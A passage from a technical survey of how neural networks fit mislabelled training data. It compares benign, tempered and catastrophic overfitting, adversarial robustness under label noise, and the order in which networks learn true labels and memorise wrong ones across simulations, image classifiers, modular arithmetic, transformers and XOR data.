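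A simulation by Kou and colleagues supports the inference. They trained a network on 20 examples with $d=100$, $\|\mu\|=5$ and a flip rate of 0.1. These settings give $s=5$, which is well outside the conditions of their theorem. The training loss approached zero and the measured test error reached 0.1, so the true error was close to zero.

### Stored labels and expressed labels

The difference between reused and new noise is one case of a more general distinction that Nikolaou (2026) draws in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, between the information about training labels that a model stores and the information that reaches its predictions on new inputs. All models that fit every training label store exactly the same amount of label noise, so the amount stored can't explain why some of them do well and others badly.

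Nikolaou's main example resembles the two-patch data. Each input consists of a number from 0 to 7, which determines the true class, and 16 random bits, which are irrelevant but make it easy to tell inputs apart. Labels are wrong with probability 20% or 10%, depending on the number. Nikolaou trained five kinds of model on 4,096 examples. All of them fitted at least 99.9% of the observed labels, and each stored about 2,440 bits of label noise. Their errors above the unavoidable 15% varied widely:

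| Model | Excess error | Expressed information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.1% | 0.007 |
| Random forest | 0.5% | 0.045 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4% | 0.406 |
| Nearest neighbour | 12.5% | 0.642 |
| Full-depth decision tree | 13.1% | 0.660 |

Expressed information measures how much the prediction on a fixed new input varies when we redraw the training set. It is zero if every training set leads to the same prediction.

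The memorise-and-smooth model is the easiest to understand, and Nikolaou built it for this purpose. If an input occurred in training, the model returns the memorised label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label among the training examples with the same informative number. There are 524,288 possible inputs, so a new one has about a 0.8% chance of matching a training input. These matches are enough to explain the model's excess error. The model makes the mistakes that Han and colleagues count in their proof, but on a test set where very few inputs match training inputs.

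The other models are trained on the same wrong labels, but some of them also apply these labels to unseen inputs, so new noise is not always harmless.

### Tempered overfitting

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new input the label of the closest training example. It fits all its training labels, because every training example is closest to itself. As the number of examples grows with the input dimension fixed, the closest example gets closer to the new input and almost always shares its true class. But that example's observed label is still wrong with probability $\tau$. The classifier's error on entirely new inputs, scored against correct labels, therefore approaches $\tau$, twice the lower bound for reused noise. If the test labels have the same flip rate, the formula gives an error of $\tau+(1-2\tau)\tau$, or 18% for a flip rate of 10%.

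Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) call this tempered overfitting in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*. They classify a learning method by the limit of its expected test error as $n$ grows. Overfitting is benign if this limit is the best possible error, catastrophic if it is no better than random guessing, and tempered if it falls in between. Kou and colleagues use "harmful" for both tempered and catastrophic overfitting.

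The results of Mallinar and colleagues are compatible with the theorem for new noise because the two papers take different limits. Kou and colleagues let the dimension grow faster than $n^2$, so a new input is never close to a mislabelled one. Mallinar and colleagues keep the dimension fixed and let $n$ grow, which they consider more realistic because collecting more photographs does not add pixels to each one.

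Their main theorem is about kernel regression, which predicts numbers rather than classes. Every target has a random error of variance $\nu^2$, so no method can achieve a mean squared test error below $\nu^2$. A kernel has eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$, which determine how readily it fits different patterns, usually ordered from smooth to rapidly varying. To fit one wrong value without disturbing its surroundings, the function needs a narrow spike, which is made of rapidly varying patterns. If the eigenvalues fall slowly, the kernel fits these patterns readily and the damage stays local, but if they fall quickly, fitting one wrong value distorts a whole region.

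| Kernel | Limit of the mean squared test error | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with a fixed penalty on complicated functions | $\nu^2$ | Benign |
| No penalty, $\lambda_i=i^{-1}\log^{-\alpha}i$ with $\alpha>1$ | $\nu^2$ | Benign |
| No penalty, $\lambda_i=i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$ | $\alpha\nu^2$ | Tempered |
| No penalty, $\lambda_i=i^{-\log i}$ or faster decay | Infinite | Catastrophic |

For the Laplace kernel, whose similarity falls exponentially with distance, $\alpha$ is $1+1/d$. Overfitting then adds $\nu^2/d$ to the error. This addition is 10% of the unavoidable error in 10 dimensions and 0.1% in 1,000. The kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network has the same decay on a sphere. The Gaussian kernel is in the catastrophic row.

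The proof starts from an approximate formula for the test error that comes from statistical physics and treats the kernel's eigenfunctions as if they were random Gaussian variables. It also assumes that the kernel can represent the true function. The derivation is not rigorous, but simulations by Mallinar and colleagues agreed with the formula's predictions.

They also trained neural networks until the networks fitted every training label. One of these, a large image classifier called a Wide ResNet, had to separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles. Its test error rose with the flip rate and levelled off above zero as the training set grew. Across their classification experiments, the curves of error against flip rate approached straight lines with a slope of about one, so a flip rate of 10% led to an error of roughly 10%. The cause is clearer in tests with artificial data, where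 a three-layer network had to learn that all points on a sphere in ten dimensions belong to the same class. There was no pattern to find, but after fitting a few flipped labels the network still misclassified some new points.

For these networks, the flip rate predicts the error on new inputs with correct labels, and that error is about twice the bound of Han and colleagues. But this is an observation about particular networks and data sets of moderate size. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová saw almost no deterioration late in training in large, deep image classifiers. They note that whether the final error is close to optimal is a separate question from whether the network did better earlier in training. A network could overfit in the tempered way and still have its lowest test error at the end of training.

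A theorem from *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) provides a genuine lower bound for new inputs. Its classifier takes a vote among all training labels, weighted by $1/\text{distance}^\beta$. At a training input, that input's own label has infinite weight, so the classifier fits everything. If $\beta$ equals the dimension $d$, distant examples have enough combined influence to outvote a flipped neighbour, and overfitting is benign. If $\beta$ is larger than $d$, it is tempered for every input distribution and true function that satisfy the paper's general assumptions. The classifier then behaves much like a vote among the $k$ nearest neighbours, for some $k$ that depends on $\beta/d$. Apart from other sources of error, it can only go wrong if at least one of those neighbours has a flipped label, which happens with probability

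$$1-(1-\tau)^k\le k\tau .$$

The error is therefore at most proportional to the flip rate, up to logarithmic factors.

*Deep lifts* (2026) derives a similar estimate for networks whose depth grows in proportion to $n$. If each label is wrong with probability $\tau$, the upper limit on the error for a network of width $W$ is about $W\tau$ over a wide range of $n$, then grows slowly as $n$ increases further. If the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than $n$, the extra error vanishes. Unlike the theorem on weighted votes, this result gives only an upper limit, so the actual error may be lower.

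### Small deliberate changes to the input

A network that makes almost no errors on new inputs may still give a wrong answer after a small, chosen change to the input. Its adversarial error at radius $r$ is the share of inputs for which some change of size at most $r$ produces a mistake. Memorised labels can make this error large even if overfitting is benign in the usual sense.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved this for every classifier that fits all its training labels. They assume that $N$ balls of radius $r$ together contain at least a share $c_1$ of all inputs, that each ball has probability at least $c_2/N$, and that no ball contains inputs from both classes. If the number of training examples satisfies

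$$n\ge\frac{N}{\tau c_2}\log\frac N\delta,$$

then the adversarial error at radius $2r$ is at least $c_1$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

In the proof, a training example lands in a given ball and has a flipped label with probability at least $\tau c_2/N$. The chance that none of the $n$ examples does so is at most $e^{-n\tau c_2/N}$, which is no more than $\delta/N$. So with high probability, every ball contains at least one flipped example, which is within $2r$ of every other point in the ball. Since the classifier has fitted the flipped label, moving an input onto that example produces a wrong answer.

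Suppose ten equally likely balls contain all the inputs, and set $\delta=0.01$. With a flip rate of 10%, about 700 training examples are enough to make every input vulnerable. With a flip rate of 1%, it takes about 7,000. A lower flip rate increases the number of examples required but does not reduce the eventual adversarial error, whereas the bounds on ordinary test error shrink with the flip rate.

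The researchers tested the idea on data much like the two-patch model. They took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, made 4,000 training images by adding Gaussian noise to them, and flipped some of the labels. With little noise, a four-layer network could not tell the copies apart well enough to memorise the flips, and both its ordinary test error and its adversarial error stayed low. With more noise, it fitted every label, and for a range of flip rates its ordinary test error stayed close to zero while its adversarial error rose sharply. The altered images that fooled the network were mostly close to mislabelled training images in its internal representation, as the proof suggests.

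Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumptions about balls with a single class and a minimum probability. Their theorem applies to any bounded, closed region with probability $P$. If $N$ balls of radius $r/2$ cover the region and

$$n\ge\frac{8N}{P\tau}\log\frac{2N}\delta,$$

every classifier that fits its training labels has an adversarial error of at least $P/4$ at radius $r$.

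The number of balls makes this theorem hard to apply. For images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would require about $10^{784}$ training images, although the effect is clearly visible with 50,000. They also prove that no general theorem can do much better, because for points on a sphere of high dimension $d$, some classifier can fit $1.01^d$ partly mislabelled examples and still have almost no adversarial error. The explanation for real networks must therefore involve how they generalise from a memorised label.

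The two-patch model shows how this can happen. With patches of 2,000 numbers, two noise patches are about 63 units apart, so no small change turns a new input into a flipped training example. A classifier that only looked up its exceptions would therefore be robust. The max-margin classifier is less robust because it adds a component along the noise patch of each flipped example, and these components affect its output on every input. For the simulation's values, if an attacker may change both patches, we calculate that a change of length 3.9 in the worst direction is enough to reverse the output for a typical input, which has length 49. If all the training labels had been correct, the attacker would need a change of length 13.8. Fitting 10% flipped labels thus reduces the change needed by a factor of about 3.5, although the classifier's error on new noise stays below $10^{-7}$.

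*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves a related result for regression. Even if the true function is robust to small changes, the adversarial error of a model that overfits benignly can grow without limit because the model has fitted noise.

Results from random flips may overstate how much real labelling mistakes harm robustness. In experiments by Paleka and Sanyal, mistakes by human annotators harmed robustness less than random flips at the same rate. They also show theoretically that random flips harm robustness almost as much as flips chosen by an attacker.

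Training a network to withstand small changes in its inputs tends to prevent it from memorising wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the images in MNIST. A normally trained network fitted all of them. A network trained on deliberately altered images failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

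## Do trained networks show the two stages?

Experiments pointed to this order of learning years before anyone proved it. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues first showed how much a network can memorise. They replaced all the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained standard image classifiers on them without changing the settings. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network with 1.6 million weights, reproduced every random label, but its test accuracy was 9.8%, about chance for ten classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger Inception reproduced 95.2% of about a million random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew.

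Zhang and colleagues also found that networks started to fit random labels sooner when the images consisted of random pixels than when they were real photographs. They suggest that random images are further apart than photographs of the same class, which makes it easier to give each one an arbitrary label. This agrees well with the two-patch model, where the nearly perpendicular noise patches make memorisation easy for the same reason.

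In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied the order in which networks learn by giving random labels to 20% to 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, and then fell. As the network began to fit the random labels, its predictions also became more sensitive to tiny changes in an image.

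In another experiment, they trained a network 100 times from different starting weights, for one pass through the data each time. With real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. With random data, how often the network was right varied much less from example to example. This suggests that some real examples are easy because they share simple patterns with many others.

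Arpit and colleagues inferred the order from accuracy on held-out images and on the whole training set. But the theory predicts, more specifically, that the network will at first assign mislabelled training images to their true classes. To test this, researchers need to know which labels are wrong and track those images separately.

### The simulated data

The simulation in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* shows the two stages on the two-patch data. Han and colleagues tracked the largest signal coefficient and the largest noise coefficients of any filter over 200 training steps. The signal coefficient was much larger at first, but the noise coefficients of the flipped examples later overtook it. Accuracy on the flipped labels fell to zero and then rose. In a second run without flipped labels, the signal coefficient stayed ahead throughout.

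The two stages occur in the simulation even though its dimension is smaller and its flip rate higher than the proof allows. Han and colleagues repeated the simulation with other signal lengths and flip rates, and used the point where the curves cross to separate the stages.

This crossing comes earlier than the change in the network's predictions, because a prediction depends on the average noise coefficient, which is only about half the largest one. In the worked example with ten filters on each side, the largest noise coefficient of a flipped example overtakes the signal coefficient at step 14. The plotted coefficients would place the network in Stage II from then on, but it still assigns every flipped example to its true class until about step 35, when it begins to reproduce the wrong labels.

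### Aeroplanes and cars

Han and colleagues also trained a VGG network on the aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on the flipped labels again fell at first and then gradually rose to 100%. They saw the same pattern at other flip rates. This is good evidence that the order of learning is not limited to two-layer networks or artificial data.

Han and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, to see what the network was using in mislabelled images. At epochs 1 and 41 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), SHAP highlighted recognisable shapes such as the wings of aeroplanes and the outlines of cars. At epochs 81 and 121, the highlighted pixels were scattered, many of them in the background. The researchers conclude that the network had switched from general features to accidental details.

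The maps are weaker evidence than the accuracy curves. Once the network classifies a picture of an aeroplane as a car, SHAP has no car to highlight, so the map will probably look scattered however the network stores the wrong label. Maps of correctly labelled aeroplanes would be more informative. The theory predicts that the network keeps its signal coefficients in Stage II, so those maps should still highlight the wings.

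Test accuracy was lower throughout training than that of a second VGG network trained without flipped labels. The theorem predicts almost no test errors at the end of Stage I, so it does not account for even the early part of this gap.

Han and colleagues also don't make it entirely clear which test labels they used. They seem to have flipped only training labels, but they write in a footnote that in experiments "we can only evaluate models based on the observed labels". If they had flipped 20% of the test labels for the first network and none for the second, even a perfect classifier would have scored about 20 percentage points lower in the first case.

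These experiments do not test the lower bound on test error. The bound concerns inputs that reuse noise patches from training, but the VGG network was tested on ordinary photographs, few of which are near-copies of training images. The published curves for the simulated data show coefficients and training accuracy, not test error. It would be easy to test the bound on simulated data by drawing inputs from the theorem's test distribution and counting the network's mistakes.

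### Timing the two stages on handwritten digits

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* reports the most detailed timings. At each flip rate, the researchers trained ten fully connected networks, each with about 670,000 weights, for 200 epochs on the 60,000 MNIST training images. Each wrong label was equally likely to be any of the nine incorrect digits, and test accuracy was measured against the correct labels.

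| Flip rate | Mislabelled images given their true digit at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Average epoch of best accuracy | Half of the wrong labels memorised at epoch | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 18.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 20.1 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 20.9 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 23.2 | 20.0% |

At epoch 5, the networks had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels, so they went through something like Stage I. They learned the digits even at a flip rate of 80%. This would be impossible with two classes, but with ten, the true digit is still the most common label, making up 20% of the labels in its class compared with about 9% for each wrong digit.

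The networks sometimes predicted a third digit after predicting the true one and before memorising the wrong one. At a flip rate of 80%, around epoch 16, they predicted a digit that was neither the true nor the observed label for 36% of the mislabelled images. By epoch 200 this share had fallen to 3%. A model with two classes cannot show this intermediate state because it has no third label to predict.

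These networks used the optimiser Adam and did not quite fit all their labels. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples, all networks trained on wrong labels reached 99.9% training accuracy, typically after 113 to 122 epochs. Averaged over the four flip rates, test accuracy fell from its peak by almost the same amount with both optimisers, 39.8 percentage points with SGD and 40.3 with Adam.

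The final test errors are 14.5%, 34.1%, 57.0% and 80.0%, all well above half the flip rate. They do not confirm the lower bound, because different people wrote the training and test digits, so reused training noise is an unlikely cause. The errors look more like the tempered overfitting that Mallinar and colleagues observed, where the error on new inputs roughly equals the flip rate. The two-patch model reproduces the order of learning in these networks, but it probably does not explain most of the test error.

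### Networks also learn patterns in the mistakes

In these experiments, the network learns the true classes first because they are the main pattern in the labels. If the wrong labels also follow a pattern, the network can learn that pattern just as early.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* includes a test in which every wrong label was the next digit up, so a mislabelled 3 always became a 4. At a flip rate of 40%, the networks reproduced 21% of the wrong labels after one epoch. Nearly all of these matches came from a general tendency to answer with the next digit rather than from memorisation. The networks also gave the next digit for many correctly labelled images, and they would have matched 19.4% of the wrong labels even if their predictions had not depended on which images were mislabelled. Memorisation of individual images began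 later, between about epochs 7 and 11 depending on the measure.

A more extreme test gave every training image a wrong label, drawn evenly from the nine incorrect digits. These labels still followed a rule, because an image of a 3 was never labelled 3. The networks learned this rule within the first epoch. Their test accuracy was below chance from then on and ended at 0.5%. When the researchers instead drew each label at random from all ten digits, there was no rule to learn, and test accuracy stayed near 10%.

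"True pattern first" is therefore shorthand for saying that gradient descent first learns what many examples have in common, as it does in the two-patch model. With random flips, the true class is the only shared pattern, but human annotators' mistakes often follow patterns too.

### Did wrong labels come first on MNIST?

After its first update, the MNIST network in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* matched a larger share of the wrong labels than of the right ones, which seems to contradict the usual order. After the second update, it matched a larger share of the right labels.

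The figures have a simpler explanation than early memorisation. Suppose the wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine incorrect digits, as they were over the incorrect answers in the paper's arithmetic experiments. A network that has memorised nothing will then still match some of them by chance. Whenever it fails to predict the true digit of a mislabelled image, it has a one in nine chance of predicting the wrong label. If it gets the true digit right equally often for clean and mislabelled images, it will match a share of the wrong labels equal to

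$$\frac{1-\text{accuracy on clean examples}}{9}.$$

| Wrong labels in training | Update | Right labels matched | Wrong labels matched | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 2.86% | 10.87% | 10.79% |
| 5% | 2 | 46.29% | 6.47% | 5.97% |
| 20% | 1 | 2.89% | 10.75% | 10.79% |
| 20% | 2 | 48.09% | 5.71% | 5.77% |

The observed shares are very close to chance in all four cases. After the first update, the network was worse than random guessing at recognising digits, which left more room for accidental matches with the wrong labels. It had not learned those labels, so this experiment is not a real exception to the order of learning.

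### In modular arithmetic, memorisation does come first

The arithmetic experiments in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* are an exception. The networks learned addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. There are 113 possible answers, so fewer than 1% would match by chance. The training set contained half of the 12,769 possible questions, some with wrong answers. With several optimisers, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the right ones, and the gap was larger when fewer answers were wrong.

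The networks fitted the whole training set long before they did well on new questions, a delay researchers call grokking. They apparently memorised right and wrong answers alike and learned the rule later, which reverses the two stages. Each number entered the network as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 17 is close to 18. A network can benefit early from a shared pattern only if gradient descent can find it easily, as it can find the signal in the two-patch model.

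To explain why the wrong answers came slightly ahead, the paper compares how much the first update helps each group. Write $L_c$ and $L_f$ for the total loss on the clean and flipped examples, and $n_c$ and $n_f$ for their numbers. The progress per example is proportional to

$$s_c=\frac{\langle\nabla L_c,\ \nabla L_c+\nabla L_f\rangle}{n_c},\qquad s_f=\frac{\langle\nabla L_f,\ \nabla L_c+\nabla L_f\rangle}{n_f}.$$

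At the start of training, both quantities were positive and $s_f$ was larger, even though the two gradients partly opposed each other. The small size of the flipped group can't explain this on its own, although the paper gives it as the reason. Dividing by a small $n_f$ also magnifies the harm from the opposing clean gradient, and a small group has fewer members that could reinforce each other.

The structure of addition may provide the missing part of the explanation. Each answer is correct for exactly one question that begins with 3. Only 3 + 5 has the answer 8, so the other correctly labelled examples that begin with 3 all pull the network away from 8. If 3 + 5 is wrongly labelled 20, however, the correct example 3 + 17 = 20 supports that label. Correct answers would therefore be harder to fit than random wrong ones until the network has learned to combine the two numbers. This is an inference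 from the arithmetic that the experiments did not test. If it is right, the small head start of the wrong labels is specific to this task.

### Language models

Language models trained on addition also learned the general rule before memorising the wrong answers. *Reason to Rote* (2025) included sums with wrong answers in the training data, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143. By step 4,000, the model answered nearly all of these mislabelled questions correctly, giving 5485 for this one, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. By the end of training, it had memorised the wrong answers.

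The results probably differ from those for modular addition because the models could find the rule for four-digit addition more easily. Many four-digit sums share the same steps for individual digits, so one example can help with many other questions. The networks that learned modular addition were not given numbers as digits.

The final models in *Reason to Rote* gave the correct answer to almost all new questions and correctly labelled training questions, and the memorised wrong answer to almost all mislabelled ones. They went through both stages without the rise in ordinary test error seen on MNIST. This fits the theory's distinction between new and reused inputs, because a new sum is not a copy of a mislabelled one.

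There is less evidence on language tasks other than arithmetic. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes work by Tänzer and colleagues, who trained BERT, an earlier language model, to find names in text with partly wrong labels. They divided training into fitting, settling and memorisation phases. During memorisation, the model's internal representations of the mislabelled examples shifted. BERT had already been trained on a large amount of text, so it did not have to learn all its features from the noisy data. The experiment is therefore a less direct test of a theory about networks that start from small random weights.

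### Does memorisation turn the filters?

Accuracy curves show when a network fits wrong labels, but not where it stores them. In the two-patch model, memorisation has to change the filters, because the output weights are fixed. Ignoring the filters' starting weights, we estimate that a typical filter in the worked example points about 19 degrees away from the signal direction at step 3. By step 35, when the network begins to reproduce the wrong labels, the angle is about 58 degrees. The noise part of the filter is then longer than the signal part, and most of its squared length comes from the few flipped examples on which the filter is active.

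*On the Learning Dynamics of Label-Noise Memorization in ReLU MLPs* (Kaltampanidis, Pechenizkiy and Pinson) describes a different outcome for two-layer ReLU networks. At first, wrong labels slow the growth of the first-layer weights but leave their directions largely unchanged. This agrees with the early calculation for the two-patch model, in which flips multiply the growth rate of the signal coefficient by $1-2\tau$. Clean and mislabelled examples then begin to compete over the size and direction of the weights.

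On MNIST, however, their experiments suggest that this competition can reach a balance before the network memorises the wrong labels. The network can then memorise them without distorting its first-layer weights much. The large turn in the worked example may therefore result from the simplified setting. If the output weights can also change, a network may be able to fit wrong labels by recombining the responses of its existing filters instead of turning each filter towards particular examples. The accuracy curves could look the same for both kinds of memorisation.

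## What changes with other architectures, data and training rules?

In the two-patch model, the network learns the true pattern first because many examples share a strong enough signal, and it memorises the wrong labels later because those labels never change. Other researchers have kept part of this setting and changed the network, the shape of the classes or the rule for updating the weights. In some of these variants the network fits the wrong labels immediately, and in one it never fully memorises anything.

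### Transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, take a list of vectors called tokens as input. An attention layer mixes information from the other tokens into each token, using weights that the network learns. If one token contains the signal and another contains noise, a transformer can therefore learn which one to weight more heavily. The convolutional network of Han and colleagues can't weight its two patches differently, because it applies every filter to both.

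Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*, analysed a transformer with one attention layer followed by a linear layer. Each input has two tokens. One is Gaussian noise, and the other is one of two perpendicular signals of equal length, depending on the class. Training and test labels are both wrong with probability $\tau$. What happens depends on $s=n\cdot\mathrm{SNR}^2$:

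| Stage | $s$ above a constant | $s$ below a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention barely distinguishes the tokens | Attention barely distinguishes the tokens |
| 2 | Attention shifts to the signal | Attention shifts to the noise |
| 3 | Training loss reaches any target, and the bound on test error approaches $\tau$ | Training loss reaches any target, but test loss stays above a constant |

The shifts in attention come from their simulations, and the statements about the third stage from their theorems. For the second stage of the benign case, they prove a bound of roughly

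$$\text{measured error}\le\tau+\exp\!\Big(c_1-c_2\big(\eta\|\mu\|^2(t-T_1)\big)^4\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\Big),$$

where $T_1$ is the end of the first stage and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. If $c_1$ is positive, the bound starts above 1 and so allows any error at all. The second stage lasts for about $1/(\eta\|\mu\|^2)$ steps, so by its end the exponent has fallen only by an amount of order $\mathrm{SNR}^2$. The theorem allows an SNR as small as $1/\sqrt n$, and the bound then says almost nothing about this stage.

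In the harmful case, the theorem doesn't prove that the transformer misclassifies anything, because it bounds the logistic loss and not the error rate. The lower bound is 0.48 without flips and 0.53 at a flip rate of 0.1, but a network that classified every new input correctly with a margin of 0.47 would also have a loss of 0.48. Kou and colleagues do bound the error rate, and their convolutional network can overfit benignly when $s$ is far below 1. Because the two papers bound different quantities, we can't conclude that attention makes overfitting more harmful.

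It is also unclear how well the transformer theorems account for wrong labels. The data definition, as printed, makes the signal depend on the observed label, so the signal would predict every label and there would be nothing to memorise. This is probably a slip, because the error calculation uses the true label. But in the benign theorem, the time to reach a small training loss $\epsilon$ is of order $1/(\eta\epsilon\|\mu\|^2)$, which depends on the length of the signal and not on the noise. In the convolutional network, this time depends on the number of examples and the length of their noise patches, as we would expect if the network has to memorise examples one by one. The transformer theorems also don't track clean and flipped examples separately, so they are not evidence that transformers fit clean examples first.

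The simulations by Zhang, Wu and colleagues are more informative about the flip rate. They varied the number of examples from 2 to 20 and the signal length from 1 to 100, at flip rates between 0.001 and 0.2. The boundary between benign and harmful overfitting followed the curve $s=C$ at every flip rate, but $C$ increased with the flip rate. So although they describe the boundary as independent of the flip rate, only its shape is. They attribute the increase in $C$ to flips effectively reducing the number of examples. The early growth rates in the convolutional network also give a threshold that rises with the flip rate. The signal outgrows the noise if $s$ exceeds $1/(1-2\tau)$, which increases from 1.00 to 1.67 over this range of flip rates.

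Some other theorems include the flip rate $\tau$ in their conditions. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) requires a signal strength proportional to the larger of $1/\tau$ and $1/(1-2\tau)$. The second term makes sense because labels carry less information as $\tau$ approaches one half. The first term grows as wrong labels become rarer, which should not make learning harder. It probably comes from the method of proof, since the conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary.

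*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also requires $s$ to be above a constant, and it limits how far an attacker may alter the input.

Transformers can also learn from labelled examples in their input without changing their weights (in-context learning). *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) tested this with wrong labels. When only the examples in the input had wrong labels, the model could reproduce those labels and still answer new queries correctly in nearly every configuration. When the queries' labels were wrong too, increasing the dimension could make performance collapse unless the signal also became stronger, so high dimension alone doesn't make overfitting benign in this setting.

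### Classes that no straight line separates

A linear classifier would be enough for the two-patch model, but not for XOR ("exclusive or") data. On a map, XOR data would have the positive class in the north and south and the negative class in the east and west. Any line through the centre separates north from south, although they belong to the same class, so it does no better than chance.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, studied a high-dimensional version. Positive inputs have the form $\pm\mu_1+\xi$ and negative ones $\pm\mu_2+\xi$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are perpendicular signals of equal length and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Signal and noise are thus parts of the same vector instead of separate patches. Some constant fraction of the training labels, which must be small, are wrong. For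 a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights, the researchers proved the following:

1. After a single step, the network reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones, and it continues to do so up to step $\sqrt n$.
2. After that first step, its error on new inputs with correct labels is close to 50%.
3. Between step $Cn^{0.01}$ and step $\sqrt n$, for some large constant $C$, its error on new inputs is close to zero.

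This is grokking with wrong labels: memorisation first and the true pattern afterwards, as with modular arithmetic in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*.

The calculation for the first step explains why. The starting weights are so small that every example has an influence of about one half. Half of the filters, on average, have positive output weights and half negative, and since $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=z$, the ReLU cancels out when we average over many filters. What remains is nearly a linear classifier:

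$$f(x)\approx\frac{\eta}{8n}\Big\langle\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde y_i x_i,\ x\Big\rangle .$$

This closely resembles the rule that reproduced 100 labels from noise patches alone. A training example's own term contributes about $d$ towards its observed label. The signal from the other examples in its cluster contributes at most about $n\|\mu\|^2/4$, which is much smaller than $d$ because the theorem requires $d\ge Cn^2\|\mu\|^2$. The network therefore fits wrong labels as easily as right ones.

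Only the signal in the sum can help on new inputs, and here it cancels because the clusters at $+\mu_1$ and $-\mu_1$ have the same label, so one contributes $+\mu_1$ and the other $-\mu_1$. With one signal direction, as in the two-patch model, these contributions would add up. We estimate that, for signals as strong as the theorem requires, the squared ratio of the signal to the random response would then be of order $n^2$ or more, so the first step would already classify almost all new inputs correctly. The early memorisation in this theorem is therefore due to the weak signal, and the delay before the network generalises is due to the XOR layout.

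Random differences between the filters end the delay. Because noise dominates each input, a filter is initially active on about half of the examples in every cluster, but by chance it may be active on slightly more examples from $+\mu_1$ than from $-\mu_1$, with a surplus of order $\sqrt n$. If the filter has a positive output weight, its first step moves it slightly towards $+\mu_1$. This makes it active on most of the remaining examples from that cluster, so later steps push it much harder in that direction. The average response of such filters to $\mu_1$ grows in proportion to the number of steps. The response of filters with negative output weights hardly grows during this period, so the filters that favour the correct label soon outweigh those that favour the wrong one.

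With 10,000 examples, the XOR theorem covers only the first 100 steps of training. It also requires a step size so small that, by our estimate, no margin can exceed one millionth by then. The network has the right sign on every training example, but its training loss is still almost exactly $\log2$, its starting value. All examples therefore keep nearly equal influence, which the proof requires. In *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, by contrast, Han and colleagues follow training to a loss near zero, and the flipped examples gain influence as it proceeds. The XOR theorem doesn't show that test error would stay low over such a long run.

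#### With a strong signal, the usual order returns

*Random Feature Amplification* analyses the same four clusters with a much stronger signal. Each cluster is at distance 1 from the centre, while the noise has a typical length of at most $1/C$. If training stops after $1+1/(4\eta)$ steps, a two-layer ReLU network predicts the true label of every example, clean or flipped, as the network of Han and colleagues does at the end of Stage I. Xu and colleagues also attribute the difference between the two results to signal strength.

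The first step again has a large effect, but now it turns most filters towards one of the clusters. Their alignment with the cluster centres rises from about $1/\sqrt d$ to a constant. Later steps refine this alignment until the network behaves much like the rule that compares $|\langle\mu_1,x\rangle|$ with $|\langle\mu_2,x\rangle|$. The analysis ends there, so it does not show whether the network would go on to memorise the flipped labels.

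Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, again used separate signal and noise patches and the convolutional network from the earlier sections. The signal patch is $\pm(a+b)$ for one class and $\pm(a-b)$ for the other, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular. Their theorem applies once the training loss has reached its target. The boundary between benign and harmful overfitting depends on $n\|\mu\|^4/(\sigma^4d)$, as Kou and colleagues found for linearly separable data.

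| Result | Size of $s$ | Flipped training labels | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Random Feature Amplification* | Above $n$ | Not fitted when training stops | Almost all correct |
| Meng and colleagues | At most a small constant | Fitted at the end | Depends on $n\|\mu\|^4/(\sigma^4d)$ |
| Xu and colleagues | Below $1/n$ | Fitted after one step | Chance at first, almost all correct soon after |

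With separate patches there is probably no long period at chance level. Every example from the $+(a+b)$ group contains the same signal patch, so a filter is active either on all of those patches or on none. Each filter can start learning one of the two opposite signals before a chance surplus has grown. Meng and colleagues prove that a positive-side filter keeps moving along $a+b$ in the direction its random starting weights favour.

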